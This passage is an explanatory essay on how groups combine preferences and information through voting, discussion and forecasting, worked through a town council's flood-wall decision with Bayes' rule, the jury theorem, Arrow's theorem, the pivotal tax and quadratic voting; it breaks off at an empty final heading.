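# Voting, discussion and forecasting: how groups combine preferences and how they combine information

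## How does combining preferences differ from combining information?

A group that has to make one decision can vote on it, discuss it, or ask its members to forecast the results of each option. Scholars mostly studied these methods separately, with formal theorists working on voting and political philosophers on discussion. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, dates the growing dialogue between the two only to the 1990s. The methods also suit different problems. A group's members may want different things or know different things, and most real decisions involve some of both.

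Suppose a nine-member town council must decide whether to build a flood wall. The members disagree about how much safety is worth. One owns a shop by the river, while another lives on the hill and cares mainly about the tax bill. They also disagree about how likely a flood is, because each has seen different evidence. If the council rejects the wall by five votes to four, the count doesn't show which disagreement produced the result.

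### Values and probabilities

Decision theory keeps the two apart with one formula. Write $p_i(x)$ for the probability that member $i$ gives to a state of the world $x$, and $u_i(a,x)$ for the value that member $i$ puts on the result of option $a$ if $x$ turns out to be true. The value of option $a$ to member $i$ is then

$$V_i(a) = \sum_x p_i(x)\,u_i(a,x).$$

The $p_i$ are the member's beliefs and the $u_i$ are the member's preferences. (Strictly, a preference is the ranking or valuing of possible results, so a member's view of the wall itself already has beliefs mixed into it.)

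The council has two options, wall or no wall, and there are two possible states, a severe flood during the wall's lifetime or no such flood. Suppose the wall prevents all flood damage, but every member loses 4 points of value if it is built, whether or not a flood comes. Without the wall, member $i$ loses $L_i$ points if there is a flood and nothing otherwise. So the wall is worth $-4$ to the member and going without it is worth $-p_i L_i$, where $p_i$ is now just the member's probability of a flood. The member wants the wall when $p_i$ is above $4/L_i$.

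Now suppose all nine members agree that the chance of a flood is 30% and differ only in their values. The shopkeeper puts the loss from a flood at 20 points, expects to lose 6 without a wall, and votes for the wall. A colleague who puts the loss at 10 expects to lose 3 and votes against. The member on the hill puts the loss at 3 and would vote against the wall even if the flood were certain. These members have conflicting interests, meaning that they disagree even when they know the same facts.

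In the opposite case, all the members put the loss at 10 points, so they all want the wall if the chance of a flood is above 40%. One member has seen evidence that suggests a flood and puts the chance at 70%, while another has seen something reassuring and puts it at 30%. They vote on opposite sides but have a common interest. Each would be glad to know what the other knows, and they would vote together if they shared all their evidence and reasoned well about it.

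Success means something different in the two cases. When members have a common interest, the correct answer is the option that their shared values favour, given all the evidence they hold between them. A correct decision can still turn out badly, as when a council decides against a flood wall because good evidence puts the chance of a flood at 5%, and the flood comes anyway. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives the example of the US Federal Reserve Board, whose members may all want the highest long-run growth and disagree only about whether higher or lower interest rates will bring it.

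When members agree on the facts but have conflicting interests, there is no correct answer to find, so the group looks for a compromise that is fair, efficient, or preferably both. A fair compromise is not always efficient. Suppose a proposed wall would leave five members worse off by 1 point each and four members better off by 5 points each. Majority rule, which treats every member equally, rejects the wall even though it would raise the total by 15 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that when some voters have more at stake than others, the rule that maximises total value is a weighted majority, with each person's weight proportional to their stake. This assumes that one member's points are comparable with another's, which many economists have denied.

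Even a member's exact expected loss doesn't separate their beliefs from their values. Someone who thinks a flood has a 30% chance and rates the loss at 10 points expects to lose 3 points without a wall, and so does someone who thinks it has a 15% chance and rates the loss at 20. To find out whether its members disagree about probabilities or values, a council must ask about each separately.

### Signals and Bayes' rule

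A signal is a piece of private evidence about the facts, measured by the known probability that it is right. In this example, each of the nine members has one signal, which points to "flood" or "no flood" and is right 70% of the time, whichever is true. One member may have talked to an engineer upstream, and another may have read the old parish records.

Bayes' rule gives the belief that a person should hold after seeing a signal. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

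$$\frac{P(\text{flood}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{no flood}\mid\text{signal})} = \frac{P(\text{flood})}{P(\text{no flood})}\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{flood})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{no flood})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the signal turns up when a flood is coming than when it isn't. Suppose the council starts at 50%, which is odds of 1. A clue pointing to a flood has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so it raises the odds to 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. If a second member's clue points the same way, it multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, giving 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the second clue points the other way, it multiplies the odds by 3/7 and takes the council back to 50%.

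The second multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent given the true state, meaning that if one clue is wrong, the other is no more likely to be wrong. If both members read the same engineer's report, the second clue adds no information and the correct answer is still 70%.

Because opposite clues of equal quality cancel, only the difference between the two counts matters. If the nine clues split six to three in favor of a flood, the odds of a flood are $(7/3)^3$, about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If they split five to four, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for a single clue. Young gives a larger example in which a hundred voters, each right 60% of the time, split 55 to 45. The margin is ten votes and each vote has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the odds that the majority is right are $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, or 98.3%.

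The chance that a convicted defendant is innocent is easy to confuse with the chance that an innocent defendant would be convicted. In another of Young's examples, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and twelve jurors, each right 60% of the time, all vote to convict. The odds of guilt are then $1.5^{12}$, or about 130 to 1, so the chance that the defendant is innocent is roughly one in 131. Young puts it at less than one in fifty thousand, but that figure is $0.4^{12}$, the chance that twelve such jurors would all convict an innocent person. The correct figure is still small, but it is several hundred times larger.

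The odds form also shows how much weight each member's vote should get when the members share a goal. In another of Young's examples, a central bank's board has two members who have been right 90% of the time and three who have been right 60% of the time. A vote from one of the stronger members multiplies the odds by 9, and a vote from one of the weaker members multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so a member who is right with probability $p$ gets a weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$, and each strong member's vote counts about 5.4 times as much as a weak member's. These weights depend on accuracy, whereas the weights in the result about unequal stakes depended on how much a person stood to gain or lose. There is no reason to expect members with more at stake to be more accurate, since someone with a lot to lose from a flood may well know little about rivers.

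Most councils have to combine both preferences and information, and the two interact. When everyone's estimate was 30%, the shopkeeper and the colleague who puts the loss at 10 points were on opposite sides. At 93% they both want the wall, and only the member on the hill (and anyone with similar values) opposes it. So whether members' interests conflict can depend on facts that none of them knows yet. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) studies elections in which one option is plainly correct in some states of the world and voters disagree about the better option in others. It identifies conditions under which even a very large electorate does not become nearly certain to choose correctly. Conflict also affects what members are willing to reveal. *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen) analyses committees whose members hold private evidence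 and have different preferences, and finds that no member's report ever lets the others work out exactly what that member knows.

### What goes in and what comes out

Voting turns votes or rankings into a choice using an aggregation rule, such as majority rule. List describes an aggregation rule as a function from the members' inputs to one collective result. If members vote sincerely, a yes-or-no vote on the wall records only the sign of $V_i(\text{wall}) - V_i(\text{no wall})$ for each member. It doesn't record how strongly each member feels or why.

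Discussion takes in evidence and reasons, but its output is less definite. In what List calls the pure deliberative model, discussion leads directly to a consensus or a compromise and no vote is needed, but very few organisations work this way (the Quakers are the usual example). More often people talk and then vote, because the discussion produces a new set of opinions that somebody still has to combine. Discussion is the only one of these methods that can directly change the values in the formula. It can change $p_i$ when a member hears about the parish records, and $u_i$ when the member on the hill hears what the last flood did to the people by the river.

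Forecasting combines several probabilities into one. The council might average its members' figures or set up a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if the flood comes and others read the price as a probability. Either way, the result is a $p$ with no $u$ in it, so a council that learns that the chance of a flood is 35% still has to decide whether to build the wall. A 35% chance easily justifies the wall if the loss is 20 points, but isn't quite enough if the loss is 10.

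### Condorcet, Arrow and Sunstein

Mathematicians treated votes as evidence before they treated them as expressions of preference. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published an essay on the probability of majority decisions. He assumed that governments ought to do what is best for society, and treated each voter as a fallible judge of what that is. From this he derived what is now called the jury theorem: if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any single voter.

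Condorcet also discovered that majority votes can form a cycle, and cycles show most clearly how treating votes as preferences differs from treating them as information. In Young's example, sixty voters compare three policies against crime: more police, longer prison sentences, and training for ex-convicts. Police beat sentences by 33 to 27, sentences beat training by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25. If the votes are preferences, the group's preferences are incoherent, and somebody has to decide whose wishes give way. But suppose all sixty voters want to cut crime as cheaply as possible and are only estimating which policy does it best. Then there is a true ranking, at least one majority is wrong about it, and it makes sense to choose the ranking that would make the observed votes most probable. That ranking reverses the narrowest majority, the 33 to 27, and puts sentences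 first, training second and police third. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right about any pair, the observed votes are about five times as probable under this ranking as under the next best.

Condorcet slightly overstated the case for majorities. Young (1988) points out in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that an option that beats each of the others by a majority is not always the one most likely to be best. The points system of Condorcet's rival Jean-Charles de Borda sometimes gives a better estimate of which option is best.

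Kenneth Arrow, the American economist who founded modern social choice theory, treated votes as expressions of preference. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he described voting and markets as methods of "amalgamating the tastes of many individuals". He associated the idea of a social good that exists independently of what people desire with Platonic philosophy, which he thought the modern temperament had left behind. Arrow's theorem, that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, is about preferences in this sense. These preferences need not be selfish, because Arrow distinguished a person's tastes, which concern that person's own consumption, from their values, which include views about fairness, and took the values to be what matters for social choice.

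Arrow's framework also leaves out the $p_i$ in the formula. Its voters rank complete "social states", which describe who owns what, how much each person works, and even which statues the town puts up. "Build the wall" is not a social state, because nobody knows yet whether a flood will come. Voters who rank finished outcomes don't have to predict what a policy will lead to, so they can't be wrong about it.

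Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, draws the same contrast between Arrow, who attributed differences in votes to differences in values, and Condorcet, who attributed them to errors of judgment. The 1994 paper argues that the two views are compatible and that under suitable conditions they recommend the same voting method. Even when the same method suits both purposes, a vote about values is not evidence about facts.

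The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether voting or discussion was the right way to combine information. His *Group Judgments* (2005) compared three ways for a group to gather what its members know: averaging their separate estimates, deliberating, and betting in a market. *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)* (2006) compared the last two directly. Sunstein largely sided with Friedrich Hayek, the economist who saw prices as a way of gathering scattered knowledge, over Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of democratic discussion.

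The 2005 article covers only questions with demonstrably correct answers. Sunstein defends this limit by arguing that a method that often fails on simple questions of fact will probably fail on disputed questions of value too, and that many disputes that seem to be about values, such as those over the minimum wage, depend partly on facts. The second argument seems right, and it applies to the flood wall. The first is weaker, because the two kinds of question differ in whether the council has an agreed standard for failure. A discussion that leaves the council with a false belief about the river has failed by a standard all the members accept. When they agree about the river but disagree about what the riverside is worth, they have no such standard, and even an accurate market price for the flood would not give them one.

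## What can voting do when members want different things?

Suppose the council members agree on all the relevant facts, including the flood risk and the costs. A vote then combines only their conflicting preferences.

### Two options

With only two options, majority rule has a strong claim to be the fair method. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes (universal domain). It must depend only on how many people vote each way, not on who they are (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that if everyone reversed their vote, the result would reverse too (neutrality). Finally, an extra vote for an option must never hurt it and must break a tie in its favour (positive responsiveness).

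The proof is short for a council of nine. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose five votes for the wall produced a tie or a rejection. By neutrality, four votes for it would then produce a tie or an acceptance. Positive responsiveness requires that adding a fifth vote to either result produce an acceptance, which contradicts the assumption. So five votes must pass the wall, and by positive responsiveness so must six or more.

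Other rules break at least one condition, sometimes for good reason. If the council required a two-thirds majority for new spending, it would break neutrality by favouring the status quo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares rules like this to the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

Majority rule also puts the fewest people on the losing side, so it maximises total value if everyone has the same amount at stake. With unequal stakes it may not, because five members whom a wall would slightly harm can outvote four whom it would greatly help. In the formal treatment in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), whether a majority vote picks the option with the higher total depends on how values are distributed across the population, and the count reveals only what share of people prefer each option. Some theorists consider it a mild assumption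 that the majority's choice usually has the higher total, but a vote count can't test this.

### Three options and Arrow's theorem

A third option is to buy the riverside houses and move their residents. Three members rank the wall first, buy-outs second and doing nothing third. Three rank buy-outs first, doing nothing second and the wall third. The last three rank doing nothing first, the wall second and buy-outs third. The wall beats buy-outs, buy-outs beat doing nothing, and doing nothing beats the wall, each by six to three.

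This is a Condorcet cycle. Nobody here is mistaken, so the council can't treat one of the majorities as an error, as a group estimating facts could. Whichever option the council picks, there is another that six members prefer. If the council votes on the options in pairs, the order of the votes decides the winner.

Such cycles are probably uncommon. If all rankings were equally likely, nine voters choosing among three options would produce one about 8% of the time, and the figure rises with more voters or more options. Real preferences are less evenly spread. List calls the high estimates a "knife-edge" result, because in a large electorate even a slight lean towards some rankings can push the probability towards zero. Studies of real votes have also found few cycles. The argument from a slight lean is weaker for a council of nine than for a large electorate.

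Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond pairwise majority voting. He looked for a rule that would turn the members' rankings into a group ranking and meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
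- **Weak Pareto:** if every member prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

A common proof starts from the first four conditions and derives a dictator. Call a set of members decisive if the group ranking follows them whenever they all prefer one option to another. By weak Pareto, the whole council is decisive. Now split any decisive set into two parts and arrange the rankings in a cycle:

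- the first part ranks wall, buy-outs, nothing;
- the second part ranks nothing, wall, buy-outs;
- any members outside the set rank buy-outs, nothing, wall.

Everyone in the decisive set prefers the wall to buy-outs, so the group ranks the wall above buy-outs. If the group also ranks the wall above doing nothing, the first part of the set has prevailed against everybody else, because only its members have that preference. Otherwise, doing nothing ranks at least level with the wall and therefore above buy-outs, so the second part has prevailed against everybody else. By independence, whichever part prevailed must win on that pair of options whenever everybody else opposes it.

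A set of members that can decide one pair against everyone else can decide every pair. Suppose the set can force the wall above buy-outs. Let its members rank the wall first, buy-outs second and doing nothing third, while everyone else puts buy-outs first. The group ranks the wall above buy-outs by assumption, and buy-outs above doing nothing by weak Pareto, so it ranks the wall above doing nothing, however the others compare those two. Repeating the argument covers every pair. One of the two parts is therefore decisive, and splitting the decisive part repeatedly leaves one person, who is the dictator.

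Arrow's theorem implies that every rule fails on some set of rankings, but not that it fails often. Most practical voting methods violate independence. In the Borda count, for instance, members give each option points based on its rank, so the gap between the wall and buy-outs depends partly on where members rank the other options. It is debatable whether this is a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Gerry Mackie's objection that the "irrelevant" alternatives include options on the ballot. In the 2000 US presidential election, the condition would stop voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from affecting the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush, and those opinions seem relevant. A more practical reason to want independence is that voters can sometimes manipulate the result under rules that lack it.

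### Misreporting and the median voter

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no member can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof, since a vote for the option a member likes less can only help that option. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule accepts any combination of rankings, always picks a single winner, and allows at least three different options to win, then either it is a dictatorship or some member can sometimes gain by lying.

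Suppose a flood committee of three uses the Borda count to choose between a wall, pumps, warning sirens and doing nothing.

| Points | Shopkeeper's true ranking | Each of the other two members | Shopkeeper's false ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | wall | sirens | pumps |
| 2 | pumps | pumps | wall |
| 1 | sirens | nothing | nothing |
| 0 | nothing | wall | sirens |

If the shopkeeper is honest, sirens win with 7 points and pumps come second with 6. If the shopkeeper submits the false ranking, pumps win 7 to 6. The shopkeeper prefers pumps to sirens, and so gets a better result by lying.

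Theorists have questioned how much strategic voting matters, because a voter needs to know a good deal about other people's rankings to work out which false ranking would get them a better result, and under some rules the calculation is very hard. Both obstacles are small in a committee of three people who know each other well.

The theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite both assume that members might hold any rankings. The committee's rankings have more structure. When the options are ordered by cost, from nothing to sirens, pumps and the wall, each member has a favourite and likes the options less with each step away from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same order, majority cycles cannot occur, and the median voter's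 favourite beats every other option.

Say the nine council members are choosing the height of a wall, and their favourites are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 metres. The median is 2 metres. Any lower height loses to it, because the five members who want 2 metres or more prefer 2. Any greater height loses too, because the six who want 2 metres or less prefer 2.

If the council asks each member for a height and builds the median, nobody can gain by lying. The member who wants 4 metres is already above the median, so asking for 10 changes nothing, and asking for less than 2 could only lower the wall. If the council built the average height, the same member would have a reason to ask for 10. The median rule would also have protected the flood committee, because its median favourite is sirens whatever the shopkeeper reports.

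Single-peakedness is a strong requirement. A council that must settle both the height of the wall and who pays for it may have no common line on which to order the options, and then cycles can return. Discussion sometimes moves preferences closer to single-peaked. List notes that weaker kinds of agreement also prevent cycles, such as when every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks last.

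The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. It stays at 2 metres even if the three members who want a higher wall would lose their homes behind a 2-metre one.

### The pivotal tax

A council can take account of how strongly members feel only if it can find out, and members will exaggerate if they know that stronger reported preferences carry more weight. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that give members no reason to exaggerate. A mechanism is the full set of rules for a decision: what members may report, what the group chooses in response, and who pays or receives what.

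There are endless possible mechanisms, but the revelation principle, which economists worked out in the 1970s, makes the search manageable. Take any mechanism, however complicated, and suppose its members are in equilibrium, meaning that each member's strategy is the best reply to the others'. Then there is a direct mechanism, in which members simply report their preferences, that produces the same results and has truth-telling as an equilibrium. To see why, imagine that each member hands their strategy to a clerk. The member tells the clerk their preferences, and the clerk plays the original game as the member would have played it. Lying to the clerk could help only if playing the original game differently would have helped, and in equilibrium it wouldn't. So if no truthful direct mechanism can achieve some result, nothing more elaborate can achieve it in equilibrium either. (The direct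 mechanism may have other equilibria that are worse.)

The same argument applies to strategies that are best whatever the others do, so redesigning the ballot can't get around Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, but using money can. The best-known example is the pivotal tax, a simple form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. A member whose report changes the result is called pivotal, and pays for the loss that the change causes to everyone else.

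Suppose three members must choose between building a wall (A) and not building it (B), and the monetary values they place on A relative to B are +10, +10 and −40. Majority rule picks A, but the mechanism picks B because the values add up to −20. Without the third member, the total would be +20 and the other two would get A. The third member's report therefore costs them 20, so the third member pays a tax of 20. The other two pay nothing, because removing either of them would leave a total of −30 and B would still win. Even after the tax, the third member is 20 better off than if A had won.

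To see why a member does best by reporting honestly, let $v_i$ be the true value that member $i$ puts on A over B, $r_i$ the value that the member reports, and $S_i$ the sum of everyone else's reports. A wins if $r_i + S_i > 0$. Member $i$ pays a tax of $|S_i|$ if pivotal and nothing otherwise, so the member pays only if the option favored by the others' reports loses.

- If $S_i < 0$, B is free and A costs $-S_i$. Buying A is worthwhile when $v_i > -S_i$, which means $v_i + S_i > 0$. That is exactly when an honest report makes A win.
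- If $S_i > 0$, A is free and B costs $S_i$. Buying B is worthwhile when $-v_i > S_i$, which means $v_i + S_i < 0$. That is exactly when an honest report makes B win.

A member's report determines whether they buy, but not the price. If the third member claimed −100, they would still get B and pay 20. If they claimed −15, they would avoid paying 20 but get A, which is worth 40 less to them than B. If the first member claimed +35 to make A win, they would pay 30 for something worth 10 to them. Members can see that honest reporting is best without knowing anything about the others.

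The mechanism has serious drawbacks. It relies on money and treats a pound as worth the same to everyone. A rich member can back a mild dislike of the wall with £40, while a poor member whose home is at risk may be unable to afford that.

The budget doesn't balance either, because the 20 collected in tax has to leave the group. If the council shared it between the two members who lost, the first member could gain by reporting +25 instead of +10. B would still win, but the third member's tax would rise from 20 to 35, and the first member's share would rise from 10 to 17.5. In general, no mechanism can always choose the option with the highest total value, make honesty best whatever the others do, and balance its budget. Some mechanisms do balance, but in these honesty is best only on average, for members with accurate beliefs about one another.

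Members can also collude. Suppose the first two agree to report +41 each. A wins, and neither pays anything, because A would still win by 1 if either one's report were removed. Neither would gain by reporting truthfully instead, and the third member would have to pay 82 to get B. The false reports are therefore an equilibrium, even though the group loses 20 in total value.

### Quadratic voting

In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) criticized economists' earlier alternatives to majority rule for having multiple inefficient equilibria and unbalanced budgets. Under their proposal, members buy votes for or against an option, and the side with more votes wins. Buying $v$ votes costs $v^2$, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

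The cost of a little more voting power is $2v$, so it rises in proportion to the votes that a member already has. Suppose a member gains $g$ if their side wins and believes that each extra vote raises the chance of winning by $p$. The member keeps buying until the benefit of another vote, $pg$, equals its cost, $2v$. That gives

$$v = \frac{pg}{2}.$$

If $p$ is the same for everyone, members buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. With values of +10, +10 and −40 and a $p$ of 0.1, the first two members buy half a vote each for A, the third buys two votes for B, and B wins. Only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to stakes. If $v$ votes cost $v^3$, members would buy votes in proportion to the square root of their stakes. The third member would then buy only twice as many votes as each of the others, and the vote would be a tie.

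Lalley and Weyl (2014) prove in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that $p$ is not quite the same for everyone. They analyse a large electorate of $N$ people whose values are random draws from a known distribution. If the average person favours a proposal, nearly everyone buys votes in proportion to their value, but only on the order of $1/N$ of a vote each. The total therefore stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, and under some conditions a person with close to the strongest possible dislike of the proposal will buy enough votes to defeat it alone. The chance that the electorate contains such a person is also on the order of $1/N$, so the expected loss of value shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The result is much less reassuring for a small group, such as a council of nine.

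*One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016) solves the budget problem by giving each voter the average of what the others paid. The others' payments depend only on how many votes they buy, so a member can't raise their own rebate by exaggerating, whereas they could under the pivotal tax. Collusion is still a problem, because one person pays 100 for ten votes, while two friends who buy five each pay 50 between them.

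Real trials have mostly replaced money with tokens. In 2019 the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives had more spending bills than they could fund, and The Colorado Sun reported that they used quadratic voting to set priorities. Each member got 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or five on each of four, according to Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019). Equal tokens remove the advantage of wealth, but they show only how much a member cares about one bill compared with others, not whether that member cares more than a colleague does. In January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that these anonymous polls broke the state's open-meetings law, according to *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, published by RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes quadratic voting.

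The Colorado vote had no independent measure of value to compare its results with. Casella and Sanchez (2019) tried to provide one in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*. They asked 313 Californians to divide 100 points among four propositions according to importance, and then to vote with a simplified quadratic ballot. Participants could cast four votes of weight 1 on different propositions, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5, or a single vote of weight 2. The quadratic ballot gave the same result as majority rule on all four propositions.

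Casella and Sanchez resampled the participants to create 10,000 simulated elections and measured how much of the possible gain over random decisions each method achieved. Quadratic voting averaged 98% and majority rule 95%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Quadratic voting is designed to let a minority win when it cares more, and a minority won at least one proposition in about 30% of the simulations. In 31% of those simulations, however, the overall result was worse than under majority rule. When the researchers adjusted the sample's views on immigration to match a larger group, the averages were 98% and 91%, and the share of minority wins with a worse overall result fell to 17%. Quadratic voting seems to help most where majority rule does badly, and in this sample majority rule was already close to the best possible result.

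Quadratic funding, a related method with a longer record in the field, divides a pool of matching money among projects according to how many people donate and how much. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports that a variant designed to account for social ties among donors ran for a year and a half on the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin and, judging by the data, appears to have made the results fairer and more efficient. This is only indirect evidence about votes on a flood wall, because dividing a fund is a different problem from choosing one option.

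### Honest votes based on false beliefs

All these methods take members' preferences as given. In the example of the pivotal tax, suppose the third member values the wall at −40 because they believe it will push floodwater onto their farm. If they are wrong, and the wall would cost them only 5, the total is +15 and the group should build it. But the member honestly reports −40, B wins, and the member pays 20 to avoid a loss of 5. The group makes the wrong choice even though the tax gave the member good reason to report honestly. Quadratic voting would go wrong in the same way, since the member would buy votes in proportion to the mistaken figure. Another difficulty arises when members hold private evidence, because what each should want then depends on what the others know.

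Even a unanimous vote can rest on false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Any rule that satisfies weak Pareto would let them fight, although there may be no shared estimate of the odds that would make both want to.

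## When does a majority vote find the truth?

Suppose now that the council members differ only in what they know. They all want the wall if a severe flood is coming and not otherwise, and they think the two mistakes are equally bad. Before seeing any evidence, they put the chance of a severe flood at 50%. Each then gets one clue that is right 70% of the time, and votes without talking to anyone.

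### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

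For nine members who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least five are right is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{9-k}\approx 0.901.$$

So the majority is right about 90% of the time. With three members the figure would be 78%, and with 25 it would be 98%.

More members help because they are more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one. If two members join the nine, they can change the result only if the vote stood at 5–4 and both side with the minority. The chance that they correct a wrong decision is about 3.6%, and the chance that they overturn a right one is about 1.5%, so the majority's accuracy rises by about two points, to 92%. The ratio of the first chance to the second is $p$ to $1-p$, whatever the size of the group.

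If $p$ is below one half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine members who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 27% of the time, and a very large group of them would almost always be wrong. Sensible people can be right less than half the time when the evidence misleads them all, or when the truth is very specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a panel voting on whether the world will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. If it will, most competent panellists will probably still vote no, because the evidence also fits 2.2 and 2.4.

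With more than two options, a group can find the correct one even if each voter is right less than half the time. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that a large enough group voting by plurality will almost certainly pick the correct option if its members vote independently and each is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. With three options, for example, it is enough for each voter to have a 40% chance of choosing the correct one and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others.

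### Correlated errors

A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The members may all have read the same report, learned the same rule of thumb about rivers, or spent the afternoon in the same hot council chamber.

Suppose all nine clues come from the old parish records. With probability 5/6 the records are sound, and each member who reads them is right 80% of the time. With probability 1/6 they are misleading, and each member is right only 20% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right 82% of the time instead of 90%. With a thousand members reading the same records, the majority would be right only 83% of the time, because it would nearly always be wrong when the records were misleading.

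This example has the structure of a later jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry. They argue that the classical theorem's two main assumptions, independence and competence, are hardly ever justified together. Voters' errors are independent only given everything the voters share, such as the state of the records. But given that the records mislead, the voters are no longer competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem requires only that voters be competent more often than incompetent, in a precise sense. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off below 100%, at a level that depends on how often the shared evidence misleads. This seems much closer to how real councils and electorates perform than Condorcet's result, in which accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

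The loss is easiest to measure when members give numerical estimates. Say that $n$ members estimate the height of the next flood, each with an error that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two members' errors have correlation $r$. Averaging the estimates gives an error with variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left(n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

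The average of $m$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

At $r=0.3$, a hundred members are worth about 3.3 independent ones, which is already close to $1/r$, the limit for a group of any size. Nine members at $r=0.1$ are worth five. So a small council with varied sources can beat a large one whose members all read the same newspaper. The same applies to panels of AI models that share their mistakes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) likewise shows that dependent sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

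The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for votes. In the parish records example, the correlation between any two members being right is about 0.24, so by the formula nine members are equivalent to about three independent ones. A majority of three independent members would be right 78% of the time, but a majority of the nine who share the records is right 82% of the time.

### Members of unequal skill

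Some members may be better judges than others, and Young's example of a central bank's board gave each member's vote a weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$. To state that rule in full, let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ is right, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ if that member votes "flood" and $-1$ if the member votes "no flood". If errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flood}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no flood}\mid\text{votes})}=\log\frac{P(\text{flood})}{P(\text{no flood})}+\sum_i s_i\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

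The prior odds are even here, so their logarithm is zero. Both mistakes are equally bad, so the council should pick the more probable state, which is determined by the sign of the sum. No other way of using the same votes is right more often. A member who is right exactly half the time gets zero weight. One who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, and is as useful as a 70% member if the council counts each of their votes for the opposite state.

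Young's board has two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. If all five votes count equally, the majority is right 88% of the time, which is worse than either of the best members alone. With log-odds weights, the group is right 93% of the time. The two strong members then decide whenever they agree, and the other three matter only when those two disagree.

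To use the weights, a group has to know how good its members' judgment is. A central bank can check its members' past forecasts, but a council may decide about a flood wall only once in a generation, which leaves few past decisions to judge its members by. Unequal votes in a democracy also raise a moral objection. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some citizens judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and that anyone excluded could fairly object.

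The best rule also depends on the members' values, even when they all share the same ones. Suppose each member loses 20 points if a flood comes and there is no wall, and loses 4 points if the wall is built. They should all want the wall once the chance of a flood passes 20%. If four of the nine clues point to a flood, the chance is 30%, and if three do, it is 7%. The best rule is therefore to build the wall whenever at least four members report a flood clue, even though four is a minority.

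### Voting as if your vote decides

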